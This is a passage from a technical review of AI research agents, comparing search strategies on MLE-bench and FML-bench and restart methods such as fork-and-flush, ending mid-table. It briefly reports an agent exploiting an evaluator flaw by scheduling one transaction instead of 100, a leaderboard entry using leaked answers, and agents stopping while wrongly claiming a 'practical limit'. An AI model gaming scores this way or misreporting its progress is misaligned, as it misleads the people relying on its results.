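*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports medal rates of 70.7% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 48 hours for a system that studies what makes a task difficult before it starts searching. AIBuildAI-2, which draws on a growing store of machine-learning knowledge, also reached 70.7%. *ScienceFlow* (Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, 2026) reports 70.2% for an agent that can return to saved versions of its workspace. MLEvolve, a tree-search agent, reached 65.3% in half the usual time.

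| System | Model | GPUs and time | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro | one A100, 24 hours | 56.0% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | H200, 12 hours | 65.3% |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | up to two GPUs, 24 hours | 70.2% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | one A100, 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | one A100, 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | one A100, 48 hours | 76.0% |

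The three systems at about 70% are too close to rank. ScienceFlow's result has a standard error of 1.2 points, and Pro² Agent's results come from one run at each time limit. Pro² Agent won four more medals with the extra 24 hours, but some of those could be luck.

Some agents may also have benefited from faults in the benchmark. As of April 2026, the official leaderboard includes an entry called Disarray at 77.8%, but its makers acknowledged that it used leaked test answers. According to Chan and colleagues, four of the 75 competitions include data that give away some or all of the answers. Together they are worth 5.3 percentage points, equal to the gap between 70.7% and 76.0%. The maintainers have postponed the fixes until a new version of the benchmark so that existing results remain valid.

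Much of Pro² Agent's success comes from its first complete solution, before its search policy has any candidates to choose between. On MLE-bench Lite, that first solution won medals in 57.6% of attempts, compared with 12.1% for a plain coding loop using the same models. After five candidates, the rates were 66.7% and 30.3%, so the plain loop gained more from the additional candidates but remained well behind.

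### Why the leaderboard can't settle the question

Each entry on the leaderboard combines a model, hardware, a time limit and an agent design. Changing any of the first three can change the medal rate by more than the gap between most neighboring entries. Switching AIRA2 from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro raised its medal rate from 57.8% to 72.2% on the 30 competitions. PiEvolve won medals in 52.0% of all 75 competitions with a 12-hour limit and 61.3% with a 24-hour limit. In the best-controlled comparison, by Toledo and colleagues, switching from greedy search to MCTS changed the medal rate by an estimated 1.5 points.

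We can't measure what a search policy adds by subtracting one agent's MLE-bench score from another's, because newer agents tend to have newer models as well as more elaborate search. ML-Master, for example, used DeepSeek-R1, while MLEvolve used Gemini 3.1 Pro. MLEvolve might have placed higher than ML-Master even with a worse search policy.

The ranking also depends on the measure. On the 30 competitions used for AIRA2, CobraAgent had a higher medal rate than AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro (78.9% against 72.2%) but a lower average percentile rank (72.7 against 81.5). CobraAgent was apparently better at reaching a bronze medal, while AIRA2 won far more golds. Similarly, *MLE-World* (2026) compared policies on 17 competitions and found that one had a gold-medal rate 9.8 points higher than another but an average percentile 4.4 points lower. One competition with a small leaderboard produced 17 of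 the 31 gold medals in that comparison.

Brilliantov and colleagues compared search strategies using the same model (GLM 5.2), one A100 GPU and 24 hours for each. At each step, a new coding session produced a candidate. Depending on the strategy, the session started from the latest candidate, the best one, one chosen by a UCT-like formula, or from scratch. The largest difference in average percentile was 2.7 points, between the UCT-like formula and starting from scratch (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 6.6). None of the differences were statistically significant.

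This result is compatible with evolution's much larger advantage in AIRA2. At 24 GPU-hours, AIRA2's evolution on one GPU was only 2.1 points ahead of best-of-N on eight. The large differences appeared at 192 GPU-hours and above, when best-of-N had nearly stopped improving. A better search policy may therefore help little in a standard MLE-bench run and considerably more in a longer or wider one.

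Brilliantov and colleagues also compared four published systems, including MLEvolve and ScienceFlow, with a plain coding agent working in one long session, using the same models and hardware for all of them. With GLM 5.2, the plain agent won medals in 62.5% of attempts on 30 competitions, and the best published system won them in 47.1%. A published system came out ahead only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, where MLEvolve's lead was within the margin of error.

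## Six strategies compared on the same research tasks

FML-bench comes closer to a fair test of search strategies than the MLE-bench leaderboard. In May 2026, Zou and colleagues ran six agents on its 18 research tasks, giving each the same code editor, model and number of experiments. A simple greedy hill-climber performed as well as the best tree search. Seven months earlier, many of the same researchers had concluded from a smaller version of the benchmark that broad exploration works better than narrow, deep refinement.

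### The first version

In October 2025, Zou and colleagues tested three agents on eight tasks, with up to 100 steps per run and three runs each. The first AI Scientist represented broad exploration, because it tests many ideas in short, separate lines of work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, represented deep refinement, because they instructed it to keep improving one solution. AIDE's tree search fell in between. The AI Scientist with Gemini 2.5 Pro got the best result on four of the eight tasks, and AIDE with the same model did so on two.

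But Claude Code completed only 7% of its steps on average, often because it ended the run itself, while The AI Scientist completed all of its own. The comparison was therefore between about seven experiments and about 100, so it doesn't show how well deep refinement works. On one task, Claude Code equaled the best score after about three steps.

AIDE also had problems unrelated to its search policy. It ran through a commercial cloud service that sometimes failed, and it could edit only one file, although many research codebases have several. In some runs it wrote new components that the rest of the program never used. Claude Code also used a different model, Opus 4.1, while the other agents used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

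More varied code also went with better results on five of the eight tasks. Early stopping alone could produce this pattern, because a run of seven experiments has little time to produce either variety or a good score. In the 2026 study, where every agent had the full 100 steps, the same measure of variety correlated only weakly with the final result (0.094, *p* = 0.09).

### The 2026 comparison

In the new version, each agent kept its own prompts, memory and rules for choosing what to try next. It passed its instructions to a shared editor, which made one model call per edit. Every agent used GPT-5.4. A run of 100 steps took about 30 hours. Each of the six agents ran three times on each of 18 tasks, for a total of 324 runs. The researchers averaged each agent's three runs on a task instead of taking the best.

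The newcomers included the second AI Scientist, which divides its budget into four stages: 10% to get a basic version working, 20% for tuning, 50% for more creative ideas and 20% for refinement. A language model records in a journal what worked and what failed. OpenEvolve is an open-source evolutionary system inspired by AlphaEvolve.

The first column of numbers below is the average normalized improvement on the test set. The other two leave out certain tasks to check how much the ranking depends on them.

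| Agent | Strategy | All 18 tasks | Without unlearning | Without privacy and continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI Scientist | Tree search in stages | 0.193 | 0.149 | 0.165 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy hill-climbing | 0.192 | 0.150 | 0.157 |
| AIDE | Greedy tree search | 0.178 | 0.139 | 0.160 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search | 0.151 | 0.113 | 0.157 |
| First AI Scientist | Separate short lines | 0.132 | 0.083 | 0.145 |
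| AIRA | MCTS | 0.132 | 0.085 | 0.143 |

The top two agents are effectively tied. The second AI Scientist had the better average on eight tasks, Autoresearch had the better average on nine, and they were equal on one. The mean difference across the 18 tasks was 0.001, with a standard error of about 0.015.

The first AI Scientist fell from first place in 2025 to last in 2026. The change in scoring can't explain this, because the system would still be last if scored on the best of its three runs on each task. It also did much worse on some of the same tasks. On continual learning, where a network has to learn new digits without forgetting earlier ones, its accuracy fell from 78% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to about 33% in its best run with GPT-5.4. The different model, the loss of its own code editor and changes to the task's rules could all have contributed.

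AIRA's result is also surprising because the same MCTS design did slightly better than greedy search on Kaggle tasks. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) gives a possible reason. Standard MCTS adds a full set of children to each candidate it selects, even an unpromising one, so it can use up a small budget on scripts it never develops further. In tests on programming problems, changing the exploration constant moved the score only between 44.3% and 45.6%, while changing how the tree grows raised it to 46.2%. The gain is small, so tree growth probably explains only part of AIRA's poor result.

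### How much depends on a few tasks

Machine unlearning has an outsized effect on the averages. The task is to make a language model forget certain fictional authors, and the score is based on a statistical test of whether the model still behaves differently from one that never learned about them. The metric has no natural worst value, so the researchers used the starting script's result, which therefore scores 0. This lets an agent gain close to 1 on the task, and all six strategies averaged between 0.79 and 0.97. On a task that starts at 93%, an agent can gain at most 0.07. Removing the unlearning task puts Autoresearch very slightly ahead of the second AI Scientist.

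Most of the gap between the top and the bottom of the table comes from two other tasks, privacy and continual learning. In the privacy task, an attacker tries to identify which images were in a network's training data. The starting script scores 0.321, where 0 means the attacker can only guess and 0.5 means it is always right. Autoresearch lowered this to about 0.03, AIDE to 0.06 and the second AI Scientist to 0.08. The other three averaged above 0.30. On continual learning, the second AI Scientist and Autoresearch again did far better than the rest. Without these two tasks, all six agents score between 0.143 and 0.165.

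We shouldn't ignore the two tasks, because a good research agent should find large improvements that other agents miss. But two tasks are a small sample for ranking strategies, especially when results vary so much between runs. The second AI Scientist scored 0.727 in its best run on continual learning and averaged 0.160 in the other two. If its best run had been like the others, its overall average would have been 0.182 instead of 0.193. This one run out of 54 therefore changes the average by about ten times the gap between first and second place.

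Repeating a run can help more than changing the strategy. Taking the best of three runs on each task raises Autoresearch's average from 0.192 to 0.239 and the second AI Scientist's from 0.193 to 0.245. However, this requires three times as many runs, and a real agent couldn't use test scores to pick the best one.

### Dense and sparse opportunities

Autoresearch had unusually extreme results, coming first or last among the six agents on ten of the 18 tasks. Zou and colleagues suggest that its rank depends on how common improvements are. If small changes often help, a greedy agent like Autoresearch can quickly accumulate gains. If most changes fail and progress requires a different approach, it gets stuck, while an agent that keeps several candidates has more chances to find that approach.

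To test this, the researchers defined a task's *opportunity density*. For each step *k* whose candidate beats the starting script, let imp_*k* be the normalized improvement and *d*_*k* the distance between the two programs. To measure distance, they used GraphCodeBERT, a model that turns code into a list of numbers reflecting how data flow through the program. The density of a run is

φ = Σ imp_*k* / Σ (*d*_*k* / *d*_max),

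where *d*_max is the farthest the run ever got from the starting script. Both sums include only the steps with an improvement.

Suppose three candidates in a run beat the starting script by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, and their distances from it are 20%, 50% and 80% of the maximum. The density is then 0.12 / 1.5 = 0.08. The researchers averaged the density over all 18 runs on each task, then called the nine tasks with the highest averages dense and the other nine sparse.

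Autoresearch came first on the dense tasks, with an average of 0.349, compared with 0.318 for the second AI Scientist. On the sparse tasks it averaged 0.035, compared with 0.067 for the second AI Scientist and 0.062 for OpenEvolve. That put it sixth of seven, counting AdaptiveSearch, an agent the researchers built later.

The idea is plausible, but the formula leaves out failed experiments, so it doesn't measure how often changes help. If one experiment in 100 succeeds on a task, with a gain of 0.5 at half the maximum distance, the density is 1.0. If 90 in 100 succeed on another task, each with a gain of 0.01 at the same relative distance, the density is only 0.02. The first task would therefore count as dense and the second as sparse, although a greedy agent would get stuck on the first and make steady progress on the second.

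The formula also favors tasks where large gains are possible. This helps explain why unlearning has by far the highest density, at 1.207, while a task that starts at 93% has only 0.045. One "dense" task is to train an image classifier under a strict privacy limit. Three of the six agents did not beat the starting script on the test set in any run, which is hard to reconcile with plentiful opportunities.

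Density is calculated from the same runs it's meant to explain, so an agent starting a new task can't know it. It is also slightly circular, because Autoresearch's own large gains help a task count as dense. A more direct measure would be the fraction of changes that improve the current script (*p* in the earlier calculation of losing streaks), which an agent can estimate as it works.

The reversal on sparse tasks depends mostly on two of them. One involves colored digits, where the colors indicate the correct answer in training but are misleading in the test. The second AI Scientist averaged 0.245 on this task and Autoresearch 0.067, but scores varied enormously between runs. The other task is learning from unlabelled images with a method called Barlow Twins, where the averages were 0.113 and 0.003. On the remaining seven sparse tasks, the two agents' averages were almost equal, at 0.036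 and 0.035.

Dropping an agent's two worst tasks always makes it look better, so counting wins and losses is a fairer check. On the dense tasks, Autoresearch beat the second AI Scientist on six, lost on two and tied on one. On the sparse tasks, it won three and lost six. The hypothesis therefore predicts the winner correctly on 12 of the 17 tasks that weren't ties. Coin flips would get at least 12 right about 7% of the time, so this result only mildly supports the hypothesis.

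### What successful runs had in common

Zou and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between twelve measures of how each run proceeded and its final test improvement. These correlations range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no consistent relationship. The table shows eight of the twelve, with correlations in bold if they reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Measure | All tasks | Dense tasks | Sparse tasks |
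|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best score so far, over all steps | **+0.784** | **+0.830** | **+0.589** |
| Step of the first improvement | **−0.291** | **−0.437** | +0.017 |
| Farthest distance from the starting script | **+0.115** | +0.043 | +0.026 |
| Spread over many directions | **−0.140** | −0.122 | −0.065 |
| Distinct solution families per step | +0.012 | −0.050 | +0.026 |
| Share of the gain made in the second half | −0.042 | −0.018 | **+0.242** |
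| Tokens used | −0.005 | +0.087 | −0.067 |
| Elapsed time | −0.094 | **+0.171** | +0.072 |

The very high correlation in the first row is partly automatic, because a run with a high final score will usually have a high average along the way. The step at which a run first improves is more informative. Runs that improved early tended to finish higher, but only on dense tasks. On sparse tasks, the better runs tended to make more of their progress late. Cancelling slow starters to save money may therefore work on dense tasks but risks discarding the best run on a sparse task.

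The third and fourth rows led the researchers to favor going far from the starting script in a consistent direction. To measure how scattered a search is, they calculated

*D*_eff = (Σ λ_*i*)² / Σ λ_*i*²,

where the λ_*i* are the variances of the candidates' code along different directions. If all the variation lies along one line, *D*_eff is 1. If it's split equally between two directions, *D*_eff is 2, and a 90–10 split gives about 1.2. The second AI Scientist had the lowest average, 1.45, and OpenEvolve the highest, 3.72.

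This is weak evidence for a design rule. Both correlations are tiny, and neither is significant within the dense or the sparse tasks. The researchers tested twelve measures, and if these were independent and all useless, there would be a 46% chance that at least one reached the 5% significance threshold.

Pooling different tasks can also create misleading correlations. Elapsed time correlates positively with success within the dense tasks and within the sparse tasks, but negatively when the two groups are combined. The sparse tasks took longer and had lower scores, which makes it look as if longer runs do worse.

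The number of distinct solution families was almost unrelated to success, but variety may still be useful. OpenEvolve had the most families per step but stayed closest to the starting script, so many of its families may have been minor variations. Token use didn't predict success either. The first AI Scientist used the most tokens and finished near the bottom.

### Switching strategy after a stall

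If greedy search is best on some tasks and broader search on others, an agent could start greedily and switch when it gets stuck. Zou and colleagues built AdaptiveSearch to do this within the same 100 steps:

1. It works exactly like Autoresearch at first.
2. From step 51 onward, it checks how much the best score has risen over the last 50 steps. If the average rise is at most 0.0005 per step, it switches permanently to the second phase.
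3. It starts up to three branches from the best scripts found so far. It uses three if more than 30 steps remain, two for 16 to 30 steps, and one for 4 to 15. With three or fewer steps left, it doesn't switch.
4. The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism from the others. Changing a setting such as the learning rate doesn't count.
5. The branches take turns, and each one does its own greedy hill-climbing.
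6. If a branch stalls close to the starting script, the agent tries deeper changes. If it stalls while trying many unrelated things, the agent returns to the last direction that worked.

AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208 over the 18 tasks, the highest of the seven agents. It came second on dense tasks, with 0.345, and first on sparse tasks, with 0.071.

AdaptiveSearch leads the second AI Scientist by 0.015, which is about equal to the standard error of the difference between the second AI Scientist and Autoresearch, so the lead could easily be luck. AdaptiveSearch also had an advantage over the other strategies. To decide whether a branch is close to the starting script, it uses the farthest distance that any of the 324 earlier runs reached on that task. An agent facing a new problem wouldn't have this number. The researchers also designed AdaptiveSearch after studying these 18 tasks and then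 tested it on the same ones.

The stall rule is also less adaptive than it sounds. An average rise of 0.0005 per step over 50 steps adds up to 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points on a task scored by accuracy. On many sparse tasks, Autoresearch never gained much more than that over a whole run, so AdaptiveSearch probably switched to branching on most of them as soon as the rule allowed, at step 51. An instruction to branch halfway through might have worked as well, but the researchers didn't test one. They also didn't test the branches without the extra guidance, or a single greedy line that has to try a new mechanism after a stall.

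Some independent evidence supports adapting during a run. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (Yang and Cao, 2026) compared greedy search, MCTS, evolutionary search and beam search, which repeatedly extends a fixed number of the best candidates. Each run had 500 experiments, and the 12 tasks included making an image-blurring program faster. No method was best on every task. Beam search often improved fastest at the start, while evolutionary search did best on tasks where changes often crashed the program.

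Yang and Cao then built a method called fluid search, which runs many greedy lines and gives more experiments to those making the most progress, while still giving some to the rest. Averaged over the whole run, its best-so-far score was higher than that of any fixed method. It nearly matched the score a designer could get by knowing in advance which fixed method was best for each task.

The results aren't directly comparable with FML-bench's. Their version of greedy search splits 500 experiments among 64 lines, or about eight per line, while Autoresearch spent all 100 of its experiments on one line.

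### Other tools, models and budgets

To make the comparison fair, Zou and colleagues removed the agents' own code editors, literature search, visual analysis of plots and ability to repeat a measurement within one step. Autoresearch normally runs inside a coding agent that can read files and fix errors as it works. Here, an ordinary program enforced Autoresearch's keep-or-undo rule, and GPT-5.4 wrote each edit in one reply.

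The ability to read files and run code made the largest difference in Brilliantov and colleagues' tests, so the FML-bench ranking might be different if its agents could do both. An agent that can properly debug a failed idea may need fewer branches, or it may gain more from each one.

The agents' edits were also similar in kind. A doctoral student classified 1,620 steps, five chosen at random from every run. Every agent mostly changed the learning recipe, such as the training objective or the optimizer. The second AI Scientist changed the network architecture more often than the others, while AIRA and OpenEvolve made more changes to the data. The similarity isn't surprising, since the same model proposed all the edits.

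In a separate experiment, the researchers ran Autoresearch with three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest mean and median improvement. GPT-5.4 had a mean close to Gemini's but a much lower median, so more of its average improvement came from occasional large gains. Claude Opus 4.6 found its best solutions earliest but finished behind Gemini. The researchers compared all six strategies only with GPT-5.4, so we don't know whether the strategies would rank the same way with the other two models.

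The ranking may also depend on measuring the budget in steps rather than tokens. OpenEvolve used about half as many tokens per run as Autoresearch, so with an equal token budget it could have run nearly twice as many experiments. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues for comparing strategies this way, including a baseline of independent attempts that see no earlier results. Equal token budgets make most sense when experiments are cheap, but an FML-bench run also occupies a GPU for about 30 hours, which could easily cost more than the tokens.

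The number of runs can also change which strategy looks best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of five optimization tasks, with 200 steps per run. On one task, reducing the cost of sending data between cloud servers, EvoX had the worst average result of the three but the best result when they compared each method's best of 40 runs. OpenEvolve fell from second to third. A method whose results vary widely between runs can be a good choice for someone who can do many runs, even if it is a poor choice for a single run.

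The best way to divide a budget also varied. With a total of about 800 steps on a scheduling task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. Zou and colleagues tested only one length, 100 steps, so they may have stopped some agents too early and run others long after they stopped improving.

More runs also give an agent more chances to find a flaw in the scoring. One task that Oved and colleagues used required the program to schedule 100 database transactions, but the evaluator never checked that it had scheduled them all. Two of one method's 40 runs scheduled only one transaction and scored more than four times any earlier result. At that rate, a study with three runs has only about a 14% chance of including such a case.

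In the FML-bench study, the agents ran their experiments one after another, so the comparison didn't count the time that parallel strategies could save. The first AI Scientist's ideas don't depend on each other's results. With ten equally long lines of work and enough GPUs to run them all at once, it could finish in about three hours. In that time, Autoresearch would complete about ten experiments on one GPU. Autoresearch's first improvement came at step 9 on average, so it would have only just started to make progress.

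## Forking and restarting long runs

A research agent can work on one problem for days, but its progress often stops long before its budget runs out. In October 2026, two groups published ways of restarting such runs from the work already done. Cai and colleagues copy the agent's files several times and continue from each copy with an empty conversation. Tan and colleagues delete everything except the best candidate and restart from it.

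### Why long runs stall

Cai and colleagues ran the same agent eight times on p171, a programming-contest problem about visiting 40 squares of a grid in as few actions as possible. The runs used the same model, instructions and starting point, but their final best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100. Each run went long stretches without improving its best score, and the gaps between runs stayed wide even after much more spending.

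The researchers mapped the runs' candidate programs to see whether the runs were stuck on different ideas. They took up to 51 evenly spaced candidates from each run and had a language model describe what each one does, so that shared code alone wouldn't make two programs look similar. The model then compared the descriptions three at a time and ranked the pairs by how similar their approaches were. An algorithm used 6,375 of these judgments to place the candidates on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.

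Most candidates from each run stayed in one region of the map, which the researchers call an *idea basin*. An agent that makes small improvements moves deeper into its basin but rarely leaves it. On AHC014, a contest problem about drawing rectangles on a grid, the two best runs were in one basin and all the other runs were in a second basin.

The researchers left out a fifth of the judgments when they fitted each map. Across five tasks, the maps correctly predicted 85% of the omitted judgments on average. Guessing would get 50%, and assuming that candidates from the same run are always more alike would get 56%. A different mapping algorithm got 83% and showed similar basins. But the same model wrote the descriptions and compared them, so this check wouldn't reveal a consistent mistake in how it judges similarity. The basins are also clearer on some tasks than others. On a scheduling task,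 they overlapped heavily and runs moved freely between them.

Agents that train neural networks narrow their search in a similar way. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a loop like autoresearch for 500 iterations on four tasks, including training a small language model. The text of the edits stayed as varied, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70%. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes agents that found a helpful activation function in the first hour, then often spent the rest of the run tuning random seeds and learning rates around it.

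An agent that has found the best approach should refine it, so a narrow search isn't necessarily bad. But by iteration 300 in He and colleagues' experiments, the gains on the score guiding the search were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate evaluations. Those evaluations tested related but different skills, so we should expect some gap anyway. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), where agents designed robots, a step into a new basin gained more on average than a step within the same one, but the number of basins a run visited early didn't predict whether it succeeded.

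The agent's growing session may also limit its progress. Tan and colleagues found that agents on AHC014 began with edits of around 100 lines, but by the time a single agent had spent $4 of its $20 budget, it was changing only a few lines at a time. The amount of reasoning behind each proposal also fell by at least two-thirds.

On another task, speeding up a program for a simulated processor, single agents produced no candidate in 532 of 763 turns, and these turns accounted for 66% of the model fees. In nearly all of them, the agent read at most one file, changed nothing and said that progress had plateaued. One agent said it had reached the "practical limit" at 1,710 clock cycles. It later reached 1,644, and the researchers' method reached 1,077.

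*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2026) reports an even longer stall in CORAL, which resumes each agent's old conversation whenever it restarts the agent. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. The agents used no tools in 98% of the run's last 1,500 sessions. An agent that resumes a conversation in which it decided to stop will probably decide to stop again.

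These observations don't prove that long sessions cause plateaus, because a good script may have fewer large improvements left. To test whether the session matters, we need to compare agents that start from the same script with and without the old session.

### How fork-and-flush works

Cai and colleagues call their method *fork-and-flush*. Forking means continuing from several copies of the workspace, and flushing means clearing the conversation. With a total budget of *B*, the method works like this:

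1. Four agents start from nothing, and each spends about 0.06*B*.
2. The agent with the best score becomes the leader and works alone until total spending reaches 0.33*B*.
3. Four new branches start with copies of the leader's files and empty conversations. Each spends about 0.06*B*.
4. The best branch becomes the new leader, and the method discards the other three.
5. The leader works alone until spending reaches 0.66*B*. Steps 3 and 4 then happen once more, and the last leader uses up the rest of the budget.

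We can add up how much of the budget goes into the line of work that produces the final result.

| Stage | Total spending | Part spent on the winning line |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents from nothing | 0.24*B* | 0.06*B* |
| Leader alone | 0.09*B* | 0.09*B* |
| Four branches | 0.24*B* | 0.06*B* |
| Leader alone | 0.09*B* | 0.09*B* |
| Four branches | 0.24*B* | 0.06*B* |
| Leader alone | 0.10*B* | 0.10*B* |
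| Total | 1.00*B* | 0.46*B* |

About 72% of the budget therefore goes to parallel branches, but the winning line is still 0.46*B* long, compared with *B* for a single run and 0.25*B* for best-of-4.

The earlier break-even calculation suggests why this might be a good compromise. Suppose that each doubling of a run's length is worth *g*, that full-length runs have a spread of *σ*, and that the spread grows with the square root of length. A line of 0.46*B* is 1.1 doublings shorter than a single run, while each best-of-4 run is two doublings shorter. Branches of 0.06*B* have a spread of about 0.24*σ*, but forking picks the best of four three times, which adds about 0.76*σ* in total. Best-of-4 picks once and adds 0.51*σ*. Forking would then beat a single run if *σ* is above about 1.5*g*, while best-of-4 would do so only above about 3.9*g*. This is a rough guide, because it assumes that an early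 lead lasts and leaves out any benefit from clearing the conversation.

In one run on polyomino, a task about packing shapes made of squares into a small rectangle, the agent forked into four branches at 71% of its budget. One branch's first candidate landed in a different basin from the leader. The jump was 43 times as long as a typical step in a single run under one mapping algorithm, and 10 times under the other. That branch won, and the run finished with a score of 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. The run was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such jumps happen. Even here, the other three branches stayed in the leader's basin, although their agents also started with empty conversations.

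Telling an agent to try something different did not measurably change how often its branch won. In each round, two of the four branches had instructions to pick a fundamentally different approach, even if the score got worse at first. These branches won 81 of 178 rounds, or 46%, compared with the 50% expected if the instruction had no effect.

### Results with the same budget

The researchers compared fork-and-flush with single runs and best-of-4 on 13 tasks, giving each method the same token budget. To combine scores across tasks, they rescaled them so that the worst run on each task gets 0 and the best gets 1. The table shows the average results for seven of the tasks, all of which have scores where higher is better.

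| Task | One run | Best-of-4 | Fork-and-flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing rectangles (AHC014) | 23.7 | 20.7 | 57.5 |
| Ordering 1,000 items to reduce an unknown cost | 24.6 | 26.2 | 49.5 |
| Packing shapes (polyomino) | 88.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| Visiting squares (p171) | 84.3 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Placing relay hubs | 72.59 | 72.74 | 72.81 |
| Small image classifier (tinyCIFAR) | 0.429 | 0.560 | 0.572 |
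| Breaking encryption puzzles (LWE-rec) | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |
| All 13 tasks, rescaled | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Fork-and-flush had the highest average on every task except LWE-rec. Best-of-4 was only slightly better than a single run overall. Its average was higher on nine tasks, lower on three and tied on one.

Cai and colleagues describe the rise from 0.47 to 0.78 as a 66% improvement, but this percentage depends on how badly the worst runs did. The raw gains vary widely across tasks. Fork-and-flush more than doubled the AHC014 score but improved relay hub placement by only 0.3%.

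The budgets also favor fork-and-flush. For nearly every task, the researchers set the budget at the point where single runs plateau. This is sensible for testing a method meant to overcome plateaus, but a single run might compare better at a smaller budget, while it is still improving quickly. The budget also counts only tokens, so it leaves out the extra computing time used by a strategy that starts longer jobs. On two tasks, such jobs could run for up to two days each.

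TinyCIFAR is the only one of the 13 tasks in which the agent trains neural networks. There, fork-and-flush beat best-of-4 by 0.012, with four runs and a standard deviation of 0.115. Both did much better than a single run, so the result supports making several attempts but is weak evidence on whether forking is better than starting from scratch each time. Some of the fork-and-flush runs also had only one later round of branching instead of two.

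Two experiments tested forking and flushing separately, leaving out the two most expensive tasks. In the flush-only version, a single agent lost its conversation at the same points in the run. In the fork-only version, all four branches kept the leader's conversation.

| Method | Rescaled average | Tasks with a higher average than one run |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.45 | – |
| Flush only | 0.55 | 6 of 11 |
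| Fork only | 0.57 | 10 of 11 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.71 | 10 of 11 |

Flushing alone and fork-and-flush had similar averages, but fork-and-flush was much more reliable. Most of the benefit of flushing alone came from large gains on a few tasks. On p150, another contest problem, it raised the average from 123.5 to 160.8, compared with 129.7 for fork-and-flush. On five other tasks, flushing alone did slightly worse than leaving the agent undisturbed. This makes sense if a fresh conversation sometimes leads to a better idea and sometimes to a worse one. Fork-and-flush runs four branches, so it can discard the worse ideas.

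The single run scored highest on LWE-rec, where the agent has to recover the secrets of 200 encryption puzzles and is scored on the number it solves. Flushing alone scored 148.4, forking alone 147.0, and the two together 144.6. Best-of-4, which has the shortest lines, scored 141.1. This may be because methods for solving different puzzles add up, so a longer line solves more of them and there is less need to escape from a bad first idea. The flush-only line was as long as the single run but solved about seven fewer puzzles, so keeping the old conversation may also have helped. With only about five runs per method and a standard deviation of 9.3 for fork-and-flush, some of these differences may be due to chance.

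Zhang and colleagues tested, on a similar set of encryption puzzles, a system whose agents start every call with an empty conversation. It scored 59.5, while the best of three other systems scored 58.0. Each result comes from a single run, but good results on this kind of problem seem possible even when agents start each call afresh.

### Where runs differ most

Forking is useful only if the branches end up with different scores. Cai and colleagues suggest that runs differ most when a task is partly within the model's ability. All runs succeed on an easy task and fail on an impossible one.

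They tested this with MAX-3-SAT, a logic puzzle whose difficulty is easy to adjust. The model has to set *V* variables to true or false so as to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Each condition involves three variables and fails only if all three have the wrong value, so random settings fail one condition in eight. The researchers measured a run's success as

*h* = (*u*_random − *u*_agent) / (*u*_random − *u*_ref),

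where *u* is the number of failed conditions and *u*_ref is the result of a strong conventional solver. Suppose there are 6,000 conditions, so random settings fail 750, and the solver fails 50 (an invented number). An agent that fails 400 then has *h* = 350/700 = 0.5.

Three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, tried puzzles with 10 to 100,000 variables. Each model made 8 to 32 attempts at each puzzle size. The results hardly varied when the average *h* was near 0 or 1, and varied most when it was about 0.5. All three models followed roughly the same curve, although the larger ones could handle larger puzzles.

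Part of this pattern follows from the scores being bounded. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and average *a*, their standard deviation can't exceed √(*a*(1 − *a*)), which is 0.5 when *a* is 0.5 but only 0.22 when *a* is 0.95. The experiment also doesn't show that the attempts differed because they were in different idea basins. It does support the practical rule that forking will probably be wasteful on tasks the model already does almost perfectly or can't do at all.

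### Forgetting everything but the best candidate

Tan and colleagues use a more drastic restart, which they call *forgetting*. Four agents work in parallel and can read each other's candidates. Three times during a run, the system deletes all their conversations, earlier candidates and feedback. It keeps only the best candidate and its score, and four new agents start from that candidate.

The researchers compared this team with a single agent and with four parallel agents that couldn't see each other's work. All the agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each method had a model-fee budget of $40 for the processor task and $20 for each other task. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

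| Task | One agent | Four parallel agents | Team that forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHC014, thousands of points (higher is better) | 795 ± 210 | 964 ± 57 | 1,103 ± 50 |
| Processor task, clock cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 ± 197 | 1,220 ± 44 | 1,097 ± 18 |
| p171, score (higher is better) | 64.0 ± 6.2 | 70.2 ± 1.1 | 80.8 ± 2.9 |
| Language-model training, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.980 ± 0.003 | 0.980 ± 0.001 | 0.961 ± 0.012 |

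Splitting the budget among four parallel agents helped on the first three tasks but not on language-model training, the original autoresearch task. The team that forgets did better there, though not consistently. Its best run scored 0.954. Judging from the mean and standard deviation, another run scored close to that and the third about 0.975.

The two papers cover 14 distinct tasks, three of which appear in both, and only two of the 14 involve training neural networks. This matters because restarting from the best candidate depends on accurate scores. Most of the other tasks have exact scores, but a trained network's score depends partly on chance, so each restart may build on the wrong candidate.

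The table also doesn't show how much of the team's success came from forgetting, since the agents could share candidates as well. On language-model training, the team had already reached 0.975 before it forgot anything.

In a separate experiment on AHC014, Tan and colleagues isolated the effect of forgetting by giving each agent 30 more proposals after its run had plateaued. In one version the agents kept their sessions and earlier candidates, and in the other they kept only the best candidate.

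| Set-up | Gain after continuing | Gain after forgetting |
|---|---|---|
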